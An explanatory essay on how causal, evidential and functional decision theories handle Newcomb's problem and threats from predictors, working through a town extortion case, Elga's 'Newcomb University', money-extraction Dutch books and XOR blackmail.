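# Threats made by predictors and simulators: when decision theories say to give in and when they say to refuse

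## Newcomb's problem, threats and three ways to evaluate a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what its choice will lead to. In most textbook problems, such as deciding whether to pack an umbrella in case it rains, nobody predicts the agent's choice. Since the late 1960s, philosophers have also studied problems in which someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. The predictor can offer rewards or make threats, and the main theories of rational choice conflict on how the agent should respond to the threats.

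Suppose a blackmailer writes to a woman, demands $1,000, and threatens to release documents that will cost her $1,000,000 if she refuses. He has predicted very well how people respond to such letters, and she knows it. Once she has the letter, $1,000 looks like a small price, but whether she should pay may depend on how he used his prediction, which she can't tell from the letter. He may have written to her only because he predicted that she would pay, in which case people who refuse such demands seldom get the letter. Or he may have acted on his prediction yesterday by either releasing or burning the documents, in which case paying can't change which he did.

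The three main theories in this discussion are causal, evidential and functional decision theory. Each recommends giving in to some threats from predictors and simulators and refusing others. Their recommendations first differed on Newcomb's problem, which contains no threat.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), her past predictions were correct 99% of the time. She has left, and nobody will touch the boxes before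 the agent chooses.

| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is better whatever the predictor did. But 99 agents in 100 end up in the two cells where the predictor was right, and there one-boxers leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Nozick reported that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but that people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0 per cent taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent taking one.

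Both camps can claim to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome (represented by dollars throughout) by its probability and adding up the results. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best, counting the act as evidence. An evidential decision theorist therefore uses the probability that box B is full *given that* she takes one box, or given that she takes two:

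- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. The predictor needn't be nearly this good. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time, and one-boxing still has an expected payoff of $750,000, against $251,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, the two choices break even when the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time.

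Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The contents of box B are beyond the agent's influence by now. Let *p* be whatever probability she gives to its being full. That number goes into both sums unchanged:

- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*, even if the predictor never errs. The causal decision theorist accepts that one-boxing would be good news but denies that good news is a reason to act. Likewise, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first result doesn't cause the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness, and defenders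 of CDT hold that a rational agent follows efficacy when the two conflict.

The obvious objection to causal decision theory is that one-boxers end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, much as an eccentric billionaire might reward people for believing something false. Many accept that an agent who sees the problem coming would be wise to turn herself into a one-boxer before the predictor makes her prediction, but they insist that taking one box is still a mistake once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison with the billionaire. They grant that it would be unfair to punish an agent for using a particular decision procedure, as a predictor would if she rewarded only people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor, they argue, responds only to the choice she expects,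 however the agent reasons, so anyone can become rich by predictably leaving box A behind.

### Two calculators and one sum

Their own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), starts from an example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both display 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, though neither display causes the other. But if we imagine the first calculator working perfectly and giving a different answer to that sum, it would be odd to assume that the second would still display 7336, because both are computing the same thing.

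Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent and the predictor like the calculators. A reliable predictor must have some model of how the agent decides, whether in the predictor's head, in notes or on a computer. If the model is good, it and the agent are working out the answer to the same question. Under FDT, one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is computed, including inside a predictor. When a functional decision theorist imagines taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure yielding "both" in the predictor's model as well, and therefore box B being empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two. On this account, no signal travels back in time, just as none travels between the calculators.

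A copy of the agent can take the place of the predictor. Suppose an agent and her exact psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on what happens in the other room and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Followers of EDT and FDT cooperate. Philosophers call this a Newcomb-like problem, a decision in which something that matters to the agent depends on a prediction or copy of her choice but isn't physically caused by the choice itself.

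The standard case for telling FDT from EDT is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion in an artery makes people fond of smoking and also gives 99 per cent of its carriers a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading, an evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. Her expected values are again $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. The causal decision theorist smokes. The functional decision theorist also smokes, but she does so because an artery holds no model of her reasoning, so a different output from her decision procedure would not change whether she has the lesion.

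Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her craving has already learned the bad news, and that smoking gives her no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the case "badly confused" and advise philosophers to drop it. But FDT depends on the distinction the case was meant to illustrate, between something that models the agent's choice and something that is merely correlated with it.

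FDT also has a gap, which its inventors acknowledge. They describe a decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function, which can give only one output for a given input. To compare its options, the agent has to ask what would be true if the function gave a different output, which is rather like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 equalled 3159. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for answering such questions. Causal decision theorists can draw on a developed account of how to infer causes from observation and experiment, but functional decision theorists have no comparable account of how to work out what depends on a procedure's output. This matters little in many thought experiments, because they stipulate a predictor who models the agent accurately, but it matters a lot more when an agent has to judge for itself whether anyone is modelling it.

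### Policies, and judging them in advance

In a variant of the problem, box B is transparent as well. The predictor has filled it if and only if she predicted that the agent, *on seeing both boxes full*, would leave box A behind. The agent sees the million. Should the agent take both boxes or only box B?

The causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. This time the evidential decision theorist does the same, because she can see the million and her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Only the functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000, and the reason is easier to see if we stop thinking about single acts.

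A *policy* is a rule settled in advance for how to act on each possible observation. Two examples are "take only B if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty" and "take both whatever I see". If the predictor is still 99 per cent accurate, an agent with the first policy finds box B full 99 times in 100 and gets $1,000,000. The other time she finds it empty and gets the $1,000 from box A, so her average is $990,010. An agent with the second policy finds box B full only when the predictor is wrong, one time in 100, and then gets $1,001,000. The other 99 times she gets $1,000, so her average is $11,000.

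The first of these is the *ex ante optimal policy*, the one with the best expected outcome judged before the agent learns which situation it is in. An agent following FDT makes the same choice because it treats what its procedure yields on seeing a full box as something the predictor consulted before filling the box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses between whole policies, though they say the difference doesn't affect the cases in their paper.

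Ex ante evaluation can depend on how early the agent is imagined to choose. Cooper and colleagues explain it as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's original problem made her forecast from the agent's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who considers binding herself to one-box at age twenty will see no point in it, since the forecast is already twenty years old. She would have wanted the commitment only from a standpoint before her own birth. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by using an evidential notion of ex ante optimality, in which the prediction varies with the policy being evaluated. The averages above follow the same convention.

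Almost everyone agrees on which policy does best in advance, but they disagree about whether that settles what to do once the agent can see what is in the boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises the case for FDT as the claim that one should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A critic can point out that an agent who sees the million and still leaves the thousand behind loses $1,000 for nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents inclined to reason like the critic nearly always find the million-dollar box empty. Someone who has received a blackmail letter is in much the same position, because she has seen how things turned out and the policy that would have served her best in advance may now require her to accept a loss.

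### The parts of a threat

Three quantities are enough to describe the threats that follow: the cost of paying, *c*; the harm threatened for refusing, *H*; and the predictor's accuracy, *a*, which is the fraction of its predictions that are right. In the blackmail letter at the beginning, *c* is $1,000 and *H* is $1,000,000, the same sums as in Newcomb's boxes, and a predictor with an excellent record might have an *a* of 0.99. Using a single number for accuracy assumes that the predictor is equally good at spotting people who refuse and people who pay, which a real blackmailer might not be.

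Without a predictor, the three theories largely agree. If refusing is certain to bring the harm, paying is certain to prevent it, and no further demands will come, an agent loses *c* by paying and *H* by refusing, so followers of all three theories pay whenever *c* is smaller than *H*. If the agent thinks the threatener may be bluffing, she compares *c* with *H* multiplied by the probability that he isn't.

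Somebody who makes an offer proposes to leave the other person better off if they comply, and somebody who makes a threat proposes to leave them worse off if they don't. Nozick, who also wrote about coercion, called the point of comparison the *baseline*, and it is hard to say in general where it lies. If the agent starts with nothing, Newcomb's predictor is offering her a million. If the million was already hers, the predictor is threatening to take it away. The expected-utility calculation comes out the same under either description, because it compares the options with each other and not with a baseline. The distinction matters earlier, in whether the agent would want to receive the proposal at all. People want to be known for accepting good offers, since that brings more of them, but not for paying blackmailers, since that brings more blackmail.

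It therefore matters who receives the threat. If a blackmailer writes to everyone in the telephone directory, a policy of refusing doesn't prevent his letter and affects only what happens after it arrives. If he writes only to people he predicts will pay, someone with a policy of refusing hears from him only when he misjudges her, which happens a fraction 1 − *a* of the time, or one time in 100 at an accuracy of 0.99. An agent can take this into account only by considering her policy as a whole, because once she has opened the envelope, nothing she does can cause the letter not to have come.

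It also matters whether the punishment depends on what the agent does or on a prediction of what she will do. If the blackmailer waits for her answer and releases the documents only when she refuses, paying prevents the release, so a causal decision theorist has a reason to pay. If he decided last night, releasing them only if he expected a refusal, paying this morning can't change what he did. It is at most evidence that he expected her to pay and didn't release them. She controls whether she makes the small payment, but his prediction has already settled whether she suffers the larger loss, just as the prediction in Newcomb's problem has already settled what is in the opaque box.

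Some threateners use a *simulated copy*, a computed duplicate of the agent whose experiences she cannot tell apart from her own. The threatener may say he will create a copy and hurt it unless the agent pays. The size of *H* then depends on how much she cares about the copy and on whether she can be sure that she isn't the copy herself. A threatener can also use a copy to predict the agent. He runs it, shows it the letter, and sends the real letter only if the copy pays. He may have no wish to harm the copy, but its response determines whether the agent is threatened, and the agent reading the letter may be the predictor's simulation, as Cooper and colleagues suggest for Newcomb's problem. The same copy can serve both purposes if the threatener uses it first to predict the agent and then to punish her.

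## A punishment already fixed by a prediction

A predictor tells everyone in a town to pay him $10 by this evening. He says that yesterday he forecast what each resident would do today, and scheduled torture next week for those he expected to refuse. The schedule is final. He won't check who has paid, and no resident can find out today whether she is on it. His forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time, both for people who pay and for people who refuse. Suppose each resident considers the torture exactly as bad as losing $1,000. Harsher torture wouldn't change any recommendation in the next few paragraphs.

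So *c* is $10, *H* is $1,000 and *a* is 0.99. One resident's possible losses are:

| | He expected her to pay | He expected her to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | $10 | $1,010 |
| She refuses | $0 | $1,000 |

This is Newcomb's problem with losses instead of prizes. Refusing corresponds to taking both boxes, because it leaves the resident $10 better off in either column, and paying corresponds to taking only the opaque box.

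### Who pays and who refuses

A causal decision theorist refuses. Let *q* be the probability she gives to her name being on the schedule. Nothing she does today can alter the schedule, so the same *q* goes into both expected losses:

- pay: $10 + *q* × $1,000
- refuse: *q* × $1,000

Refusing is better by $10 whatever *q* is.

An evidential decision theorist uses the probability that her name is on the schedule given that she pays, which is 0.01, and given that she refuses, which is 0.99:

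- pay: $10 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $20
- refuse: 0.99 × $1,000 = $990

She pays, and she would still pay if the predictor were much less accurate. Paying has the lower expected loss whenever *c* + (1 − *a*) × *H* is less than *a* × *H*, which with these sums means any accuracy above 50.5 per cent. A predictor that good could realistically exist. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that somebody with present-day technology could predict people well enough to make the evidential and causal theories disagree, using only statistical patterns in their histories and in what a brief examination reveals.

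The functional decision theorist also pays, and her sums are the same $20 and $990. She pays even though Yudkowsky and Soares present their theory as one that resists extortion, because this predictor, like the blackmailer who writes to everyone in the telephone directory, threatens the whole town whatever its residents are like. A policy of refusing wouldn't spare her the announcement, and it would bring a 99 per cent chance of torture.

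Both recommendations to pay depend on how the predictor achieves his 0.99 accuracy. Suppose he based his forecasts on a questionnaire about stubbornness that residents filled in last year. A resident who remembers ticking "very stubborn" already has most of the evidence that she will be punished, and whether she pays today tells her little more. Evidential decision theory might then tell her to refuse. So might functional decision theory, if a questionnaire about stubbornness is no more a model of her reasoning than an arterial lesion is. Neal excludes such cases by requiring that, in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the agent knows, including how her own deliberation is going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. The town's predictor has to be 99 per cent accurate in this sense.

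### "Bring on the torture"

The causal decision theorist knows that she will refuse to pay and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. She is about 99 per cent sure that her name is on the schedule for torture, but she still keeps her $10.

She dreads the torture as much as her neighbours do, though her refusal may sound like bravado or like caring more about $10 than about her own safety. Nearly everyone who refuses is tortured, but refusing doesn't cause the torture, because neither paying nor refusing can change whether her name is on the schedule. With *q* at 0.99, she therefore expects to lose $990 if she refuses and $1,000 if she pays.

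*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about people who reason like this. Professor Causey works in a building where each electrical socket has a scanner that predicts whether an approaching person will stick a finger in. If the scanner predicts a touch, the socket shocks the person if they touch it and remotely gives them a slightly worse shock if they don't. If the scanner predicts no touch, the socket shocks nobody and plays a pleasant melody if touched, though nobody has ever heard it. Touching is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey touches every socket he passes, and every socket shocks him. The cats and the first-year students leave the sockets alone and come to no harm.

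The play then makes the evidential decision theorist look just as bad. Last week a device on the ceiling predicted whether Professor Evidentia would use a stun gun on her visitor today. If it predicted that she would, it left the visitor alone. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it immediately gave the visitor twenty shocks. Evidentia wants her visitor to suffer as few shocks as possible, so she takes aim. Her choice has the same structure as the town's threat, with a *c* of one shock and an *H* of twenty, except that the visitor bears both and the punishment, if there was one, is already over. The visitor remembers whether she got the twenty shocks and offers to say. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because once she knew, she would see no point in firing, and so the device would probably have predicted that she wouldn't fire and shocked the visitor.

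A resident of the town who follows evidential decision theory has the same reason not to look. Suppose the predictor will show the schedule to anyone who asks, and his forecasts took into account who would ask. If she looks, she will refuse to pay whatever she finds, because paying would no longer give her any evidence about whether she is on the schedule. Her expected loss is therefore $990 if she looks and $20 if she doesn't, so she should be willing to spend up to $970 to avoid seeing it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theorists never put a negative value on information. A functional decision theorist could read the schedule, find her name missing and still pay the $10, just as she leaves the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent.

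Elga thinks that the two professors' situations differ only superficially, so anyone who finds Causey absurd should side with Evidentia. He conjectures that our intuitions are wrong in at least one of the cases, perhaps because we quietly suspect that the sockets are ordinary. If Causey took that suspicion seriously enough, causal decision theory would require him to stop.

The resident of the town may suspect that the predictor is lying about the schedule and will torture whoever hasn't paid by this evening. If she gives this a probability of *s*, paying reduces her expected loss by *s* × $1,000 and costs $10, so a causal decision theorist should pay if *s* is above 1 per cent. She should refuse only if she is at least 99 per cent sure that the punishment is already fixed. Hardly anyone would be that sure about a real threat, which may be part of why refusing seems so reckless.

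She also has to be sure that she isn't a simulation used to make the forecast. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness, which defines a mind by how it works and not by what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. Her refusal might then cause a name to be put on the schedule. Neal concludes that causal decision theory correctly recommends one-boxing when the predictor uses such simulations and two-boxing when he relies on statistics.

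### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose 1,000 of the town's residents pay and 1,000 refuse. The payers hand over $10,000 in total and ten of them suffer the torture, for an average loss of $20 each. Of the refusers, 990 suffer it, for an average loss of $990. Anyone who thinks refusing is the rational choice has to explain why refusers end up so much worse off.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) gives the usual form of the objection, which is an evidential decision theorist's question to a causal one: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causalists answer that the two groups never had the same options. A typical refuser was on the schedule before she started deliberating, so she could lose either $1,000 or $1,010, and she chose the smaller loss. A typical payer chose to lose $10 when he could have lost nothing. On this view the predictor punishes rational people, just as Newcomb's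 predictor rewards irrational ones. Causey can likewise say that people like him get a shock whatever they choose, and that he picks the milder one.

Opponents can dispute what counts as an open outcome, since any refuser could have paid and nearly everyone who pays escapes. Greene doesn't think the riches vindicate evidential decision theory, because its success in Newcomb problems doesn't carry over to other kinds of problem. The causalist is at least right that someone whose name is already on the schedule cannot escape unharmed. The question about riches would be harder to answer if that person could avoid any loss and chose not to.

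### Volunteering to lose money

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes such a case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and he knows it. Any box he buys holds money only if she predicted wrongly, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, 25 cents less than he pays. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend buying neither box.

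The causal decision theorist buys a box. He can't affect what is in the boxes, so he asks how likely each one already is to hold money. At least one must be full, because the seller can't have expected him to buy both. His probabilities for the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it for $1, although once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

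A causalist can object that this is only an expected loss, and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box and expects, as any onlooker would, to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, though he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss to the person who accepts it a Dutch book.

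It is hard to argue that this seller punishes rational people, because the buyer is free to buy nothing and keep all his money. One causalist answer is that a sensible buyer would make himself unpredictable. If he tosses a coin to choose a box, the seller is right only half the time, and he gains 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory never strictly prefers the coin, and that a seller who can see him toss it could empty both boxes in response. If the buyer is a computer program whose code she has read, it may have no way to make itself unpredictable to her. She also doesn't need to be right 75 per cent of the time, since any accuracy better than chance is enough if she adjusts the prize. People can be predicted better than chance. One rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

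Another answer is that Monday's choice need not fit with Tuesday's, since causal decision theorists already accept that an agent may pay to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction and then prefer two boxes after it. But in Newcomb's problem the prediction comes between the two choices and ends the agent's influence over what is in the box. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. This answer also doesn't help the buyer in the simpler case, who makes only one choice.

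A causalist does better to change the theory a little. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities for each box instead of a single one, and judge each option by the worst of them. He then buys neither box, because each might well be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In the town, a resident who reasons this way would also refuse to pay, because refusing is $10 better under every probability she considers. Their case is therefore a serious problem for orthodox causal decision theory, but it doesn't show that the resident should pay.

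### If the predictor acted because people pay

So far it hasn't mattered why the predictor threatened the town. Suppose that he wanted the money, and that before announcing anything he forecast whether people who reason as this resident does would pay. Had he expected them to refuse, he would have dropped the scheme. Let this forecast also be right 99 per cent of the time, with errors independent of those in his later forecast of her own choice. Judged in advance, her expected losses are now:

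- a policy of paying: 0.99 × $20 = $19.80
- a policy of refusing: 0.01 × $990 = $9.90

The functional decision theorist now refuses, even if she hears the announcement and has a 99 per cent chance of being on the schedule, because a policy of refusing usually prevents the announcement. The evidential decision theorist still pays. She has heard the announcement, so she takes the scheme's existence as given, and her expected losses are still $20 if she pays and $990 if she refuses.

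The causal decision theorist refuses for her usual reason, that the schedule is already fixed. She loses less on average than the evidential decision theorist, because the predictor seldom targets people like her. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, usually made against causal decision theory, therefore supports it here.

The functional decision theorist's change of mind depends on whose reasoning the predictor consulted and whether he acted on what he foresaw. If he looked only at neighbours who think quite differently from her, or would have gone ahead whatever he foresaw, her refusal wouldn't have stopped him, and she should pay as she did at first. She has to judge which kind of predictor she faces, and he has an incentive to tell her that he would have gone ahead anyway.

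## XOR blackmail: paying for good news

The town's predictor decided whom to torture by forecasting what they would do. In XOR blackmail, the disaster does not depend on the agent's choice or on anyone's forecast of it, but a predictor can still get an evidential decision theorist to pay him by wording a letter carefully.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, called the original version evidential blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. It hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and it puts the chance of a scandal that forces him out at 0.4 per cent. A scandal would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has found out whether there is a scandal, and she can predict the agent's behaviour perfectly because she has its source code. She sends the agent a message asking for $100 million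 in only two cases. Either there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. She explains all this in the message but doesn't say which case is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner who has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. They call the case XOR blackmail, after the "exclusive or" of logic and programming, which is true only when exactly one of two statements is true. An ordinary "or" often allows both. The letter amounts to "either you have termites or you are going to pay me, and not both".

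| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

The letter is therefore true whenever anyone gets it.

### Three responses to the letter

The evidential decision theorist pays. Given that she has the letter, she has no termites and loses $1,000 if she pays, but has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. In the original version, she loses $100 million if she pays and $150 million if she refuses.

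The causal decision theorist refuses. Let *p* be her probability that the house has termites. Paying can't change whether the house has termites, so her expected loss is *p* × $1,000,000 if she refuses and $1,000 more if she pays.

The functional decision theorist also refuses. She thinks the predictor consulted her decision procedure, so she sees herself as choosing between the two columns of the table. The column determines whether she hears from the predictor, but the chance of being in the bottom row is the same in both. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) says that paying only changes when the letter is sent.

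The two refusers would give different accounts of what they avoided. Suppose both got the letter and have termites. The causal decision theorist says that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. But that would make the letter false and the infallible predictor wrong. The functional decision theorist says the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter, so she would have had termites without being told. Yudkowsky and Soares think the causal answer reflects the same mistake that makes causal decision theorists take two boxes, although here it does them no harm.

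Before the letter arrives, a homeowner's willingness to pay is not evidence about whether her house has termites. The letter creates the connection, because the predictor sends it only to homeowners who either would pay and have no termites or would refuse and have termites. The opposite happens in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where seeing the million removes what *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls the "news value" of the agent's choice.

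The letter's value as evidence of termites also depends on how the homeowner decides whether to pay. Melas Kyriazi (2023), in *XOR Blackmail*, considers someone with a 10 per cent chance of termites who flips a fair coin to decide. If the predictor can foresee the coin, she gets a letter half the time, and her chance of termites after getting one is still 10 per cent. If she were certain to refuse, the letter would mean she definitely had termites, and if she were certain to pay, it would mean she definitely didn't.

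### What each policy costs

Suppose 1,000 artificial agents with a policy of paying face the original problem, and so do 1,000 with a policy of refusing. With a 0.4 per cent chance of scandal, we should expect:

| | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scandals | 4 | 4 |
| Messages received | 996 | 4 |
| Paid to the researcher | $99,600 million | $0 |
| Lost to scandals | $600 million | $600 million |
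| Average loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

The payers pay an average of $99.6 million each and have as many scandals as those who refuse. The researcher never writes to a payer whose scandal is real, so payers get no warning either.

An evidentialist can still ask her "Why ain'cha rich?" question about the agents who received a message, since the payers among them lost $100 million each and the refusers lost $150 million each. But the only refusers who received one were the four with a scandal, so she is comparing lucky payers with unlucky refusers. The other 996 refusers lost nothing, and refusers do better than payers when we count everybody. Causalists make much the same complaint about comparing one-boxers with two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but there one-boxers do better even when we count everybody.

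These figures assume a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to substitute a fallible one, and they are right about the termite case. If the homeowner starts with a 1 per cent chance of termites and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, her chance of termites given that she receives the letter and refuses to pay is 50 per cent, so her expected loss is $500,000. If she pays, her expected loss is about $1,100.

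The stock-market version depends more on the researcher's accuracy. Scandals are so rare that, if she is right 99 per cent of the time, most messages to refusers would result from her mistakes. Someone who received the message and refused would face only about a 28 per cent chance of a scandal, for an expected loss of about $43 million, so an evidential decision theorist would keep its $100 million. It would pay only if she were right at least about 99.8 per cent of the time, assuming that her errors are independent of whether there is a scandal.

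### Tickles and ratification

Evidentialists already had defences against this sort of complaint. In one, which they use in the smoking lesion case, they reply that someone who notices her craving has already learned the bad news. The philosopher Ellery Eells, who developed this *tickle defence*, held that an agent can feel the pull (the "tickle") of her beliefs and desires before she acts.

The tickle defence doesn't help the homeowner. She already knows that she wants to keep her money and not have termites. The letter ties the state of her house to whether she pays, so paying remains good news however well she knows her own desires. Soares and Levinstein chose this case over the smoking lesion partly for that reason. *New paper* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares directed at the time, claims that the modifications that let evidential decision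 theory recommend smoking can't stop it from recommending payment in XOR blackmail. The tickle defence would help only against a worse predictor, such as one who relied on a questionnaire whose answers she remembered. The defence is unfinished even for other problems, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) concludes that it needs more work before it can fully reconcile the evidential and causal theories.

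Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed a different fix, which was to choose only *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming the agent has made a final decision to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this doesn't help either, because an evidential decision theorist pays even when she knows she is going to pay.

Whether they are right depends on exactly what the predictor foresees. Jeffrey's ratifiability test separates deciding from doing, since something might stop a person from carrying out her decision. Suppose the predictor foresees only her final decision. Once she has decided to pay, she can be sure that she has no termites, and she would do better not to hand over the money after all. So paying isn't ratifiable, but refusing is. If the predictor instead foresees the payment itself, failing to hand over the money would mean that she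 has termites, so paying is ratifiable. The letter is about payment, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the case as they wrote it. It is a bit uncomfortable, though, that a small change in wording would reverse the result.

Ratification can also make an evidential decision theorist take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, so she would lose her best-known advantage over the causalist. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modification that has the same drawback. Under it, the agent holds fixed anything that matters to her and is correlated with her act but not caused by it, which includes the contents of Newcomb's opaque box as well as the termites.

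The homeowner could also keep her $1,000 by being completely certain that she will refuse. Evidential decision theory evaluates paying by supposing that she pays, and the calculation is undefined if she gives that a probability of zero. But the same trick would "justify" any choice, since someone certain that she will take $1 when she could have $100 can't evaluate taking the $100 either.

A little uncertainty isn't enough to fix this. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a woman who almost always takes the $1. She would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck her brain, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Taking the $100 would be evidence that she needs the check-up, so she takes the $1. They agree with the philosopher James Joyce that a theory deserves no credit if someone else has to find the right act first and then convince the agent that she will choose it.

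### Deciding before the letter arrives

An evidential decision theorist who hasn't yet heard from the researcher agrees with everyone else that refusing is the best policy. At that point, her policy is no evidence about the scandal, so she prefers refusing, with an expected loss of $0.6 million, to paying, with an expected loss of $100.2 million. She would spend up to $99.6 million to bind herself to refuse.

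She would want to bind herself to refuse even if the researcher had already made the prediction, because doing so would be evidence that the researcher had foreseen a refusal. Once she learns that the message has come, she would rather be free to pay.

Precommitment only helps someone who foresees the problem and can bind herself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a more general remedy, in which the agent always follows the ex ante optimal policy. They call such decision theories *updateless*, after the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

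Updateless reasoning can still be evidential. An agent can compare its expected loss given a policy of paying with its expected loss given a policy of refusing, without taking the message into account. The expected losses are again $100.2 million for paying and $0.6 million for refusing, so it refuses. The ex ante standard that Cooper and colleagues use for Newcomb's problem also works this way. Treating its own choice as evidence therefore leads an agent to pay the researcher only if it has already taken the message into account.

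Yudkowsky and Soares mention a possible evidential version of functional decision theory, which would condition on the output of the agent's decision procedure. They don't adopt it, because nobody has defined the probability of an event given that a procedure yields an output it doesn't in fact yield.

An updateless homeowner refuses to pay, which leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not she has termites. In other problems, updateless reasoning can require an agent to accept a loss she can see, such as leaving the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Nor does it solve every problem for evidential decision theory. If an arterial lesion affected which policies people adopt, then having a policy of smoking would be bad news from the start, and an updateless evidentialist would still abstain. Some philosophers would also say that an updateless evidentialist is no longer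 an evidential decision theorist in the usual sense.

### Managing the news

In 1981, writing about Newcomb's problem, the philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news" and said that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about the theory but picked a poor example, since functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, though not for the sake of good news.

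XOR blackmail is a better example. Suppose the homeowner who has received the letter can have a free termite inspection before deciding whether to pay, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate about what she will do, including whether she will accept the inspection. Like the town's resident who avoids seeing the schedule, she knows that she wouldn't pay once she had looked. Accepting the inspection is therefore as strong a sign of termites as refusing to pay. If she thought the chance of termites was 1 per cent before the letter arrived, either choice would imply a 50 per cent chance. An evidential decision theorist would turn down the inspection and pay.

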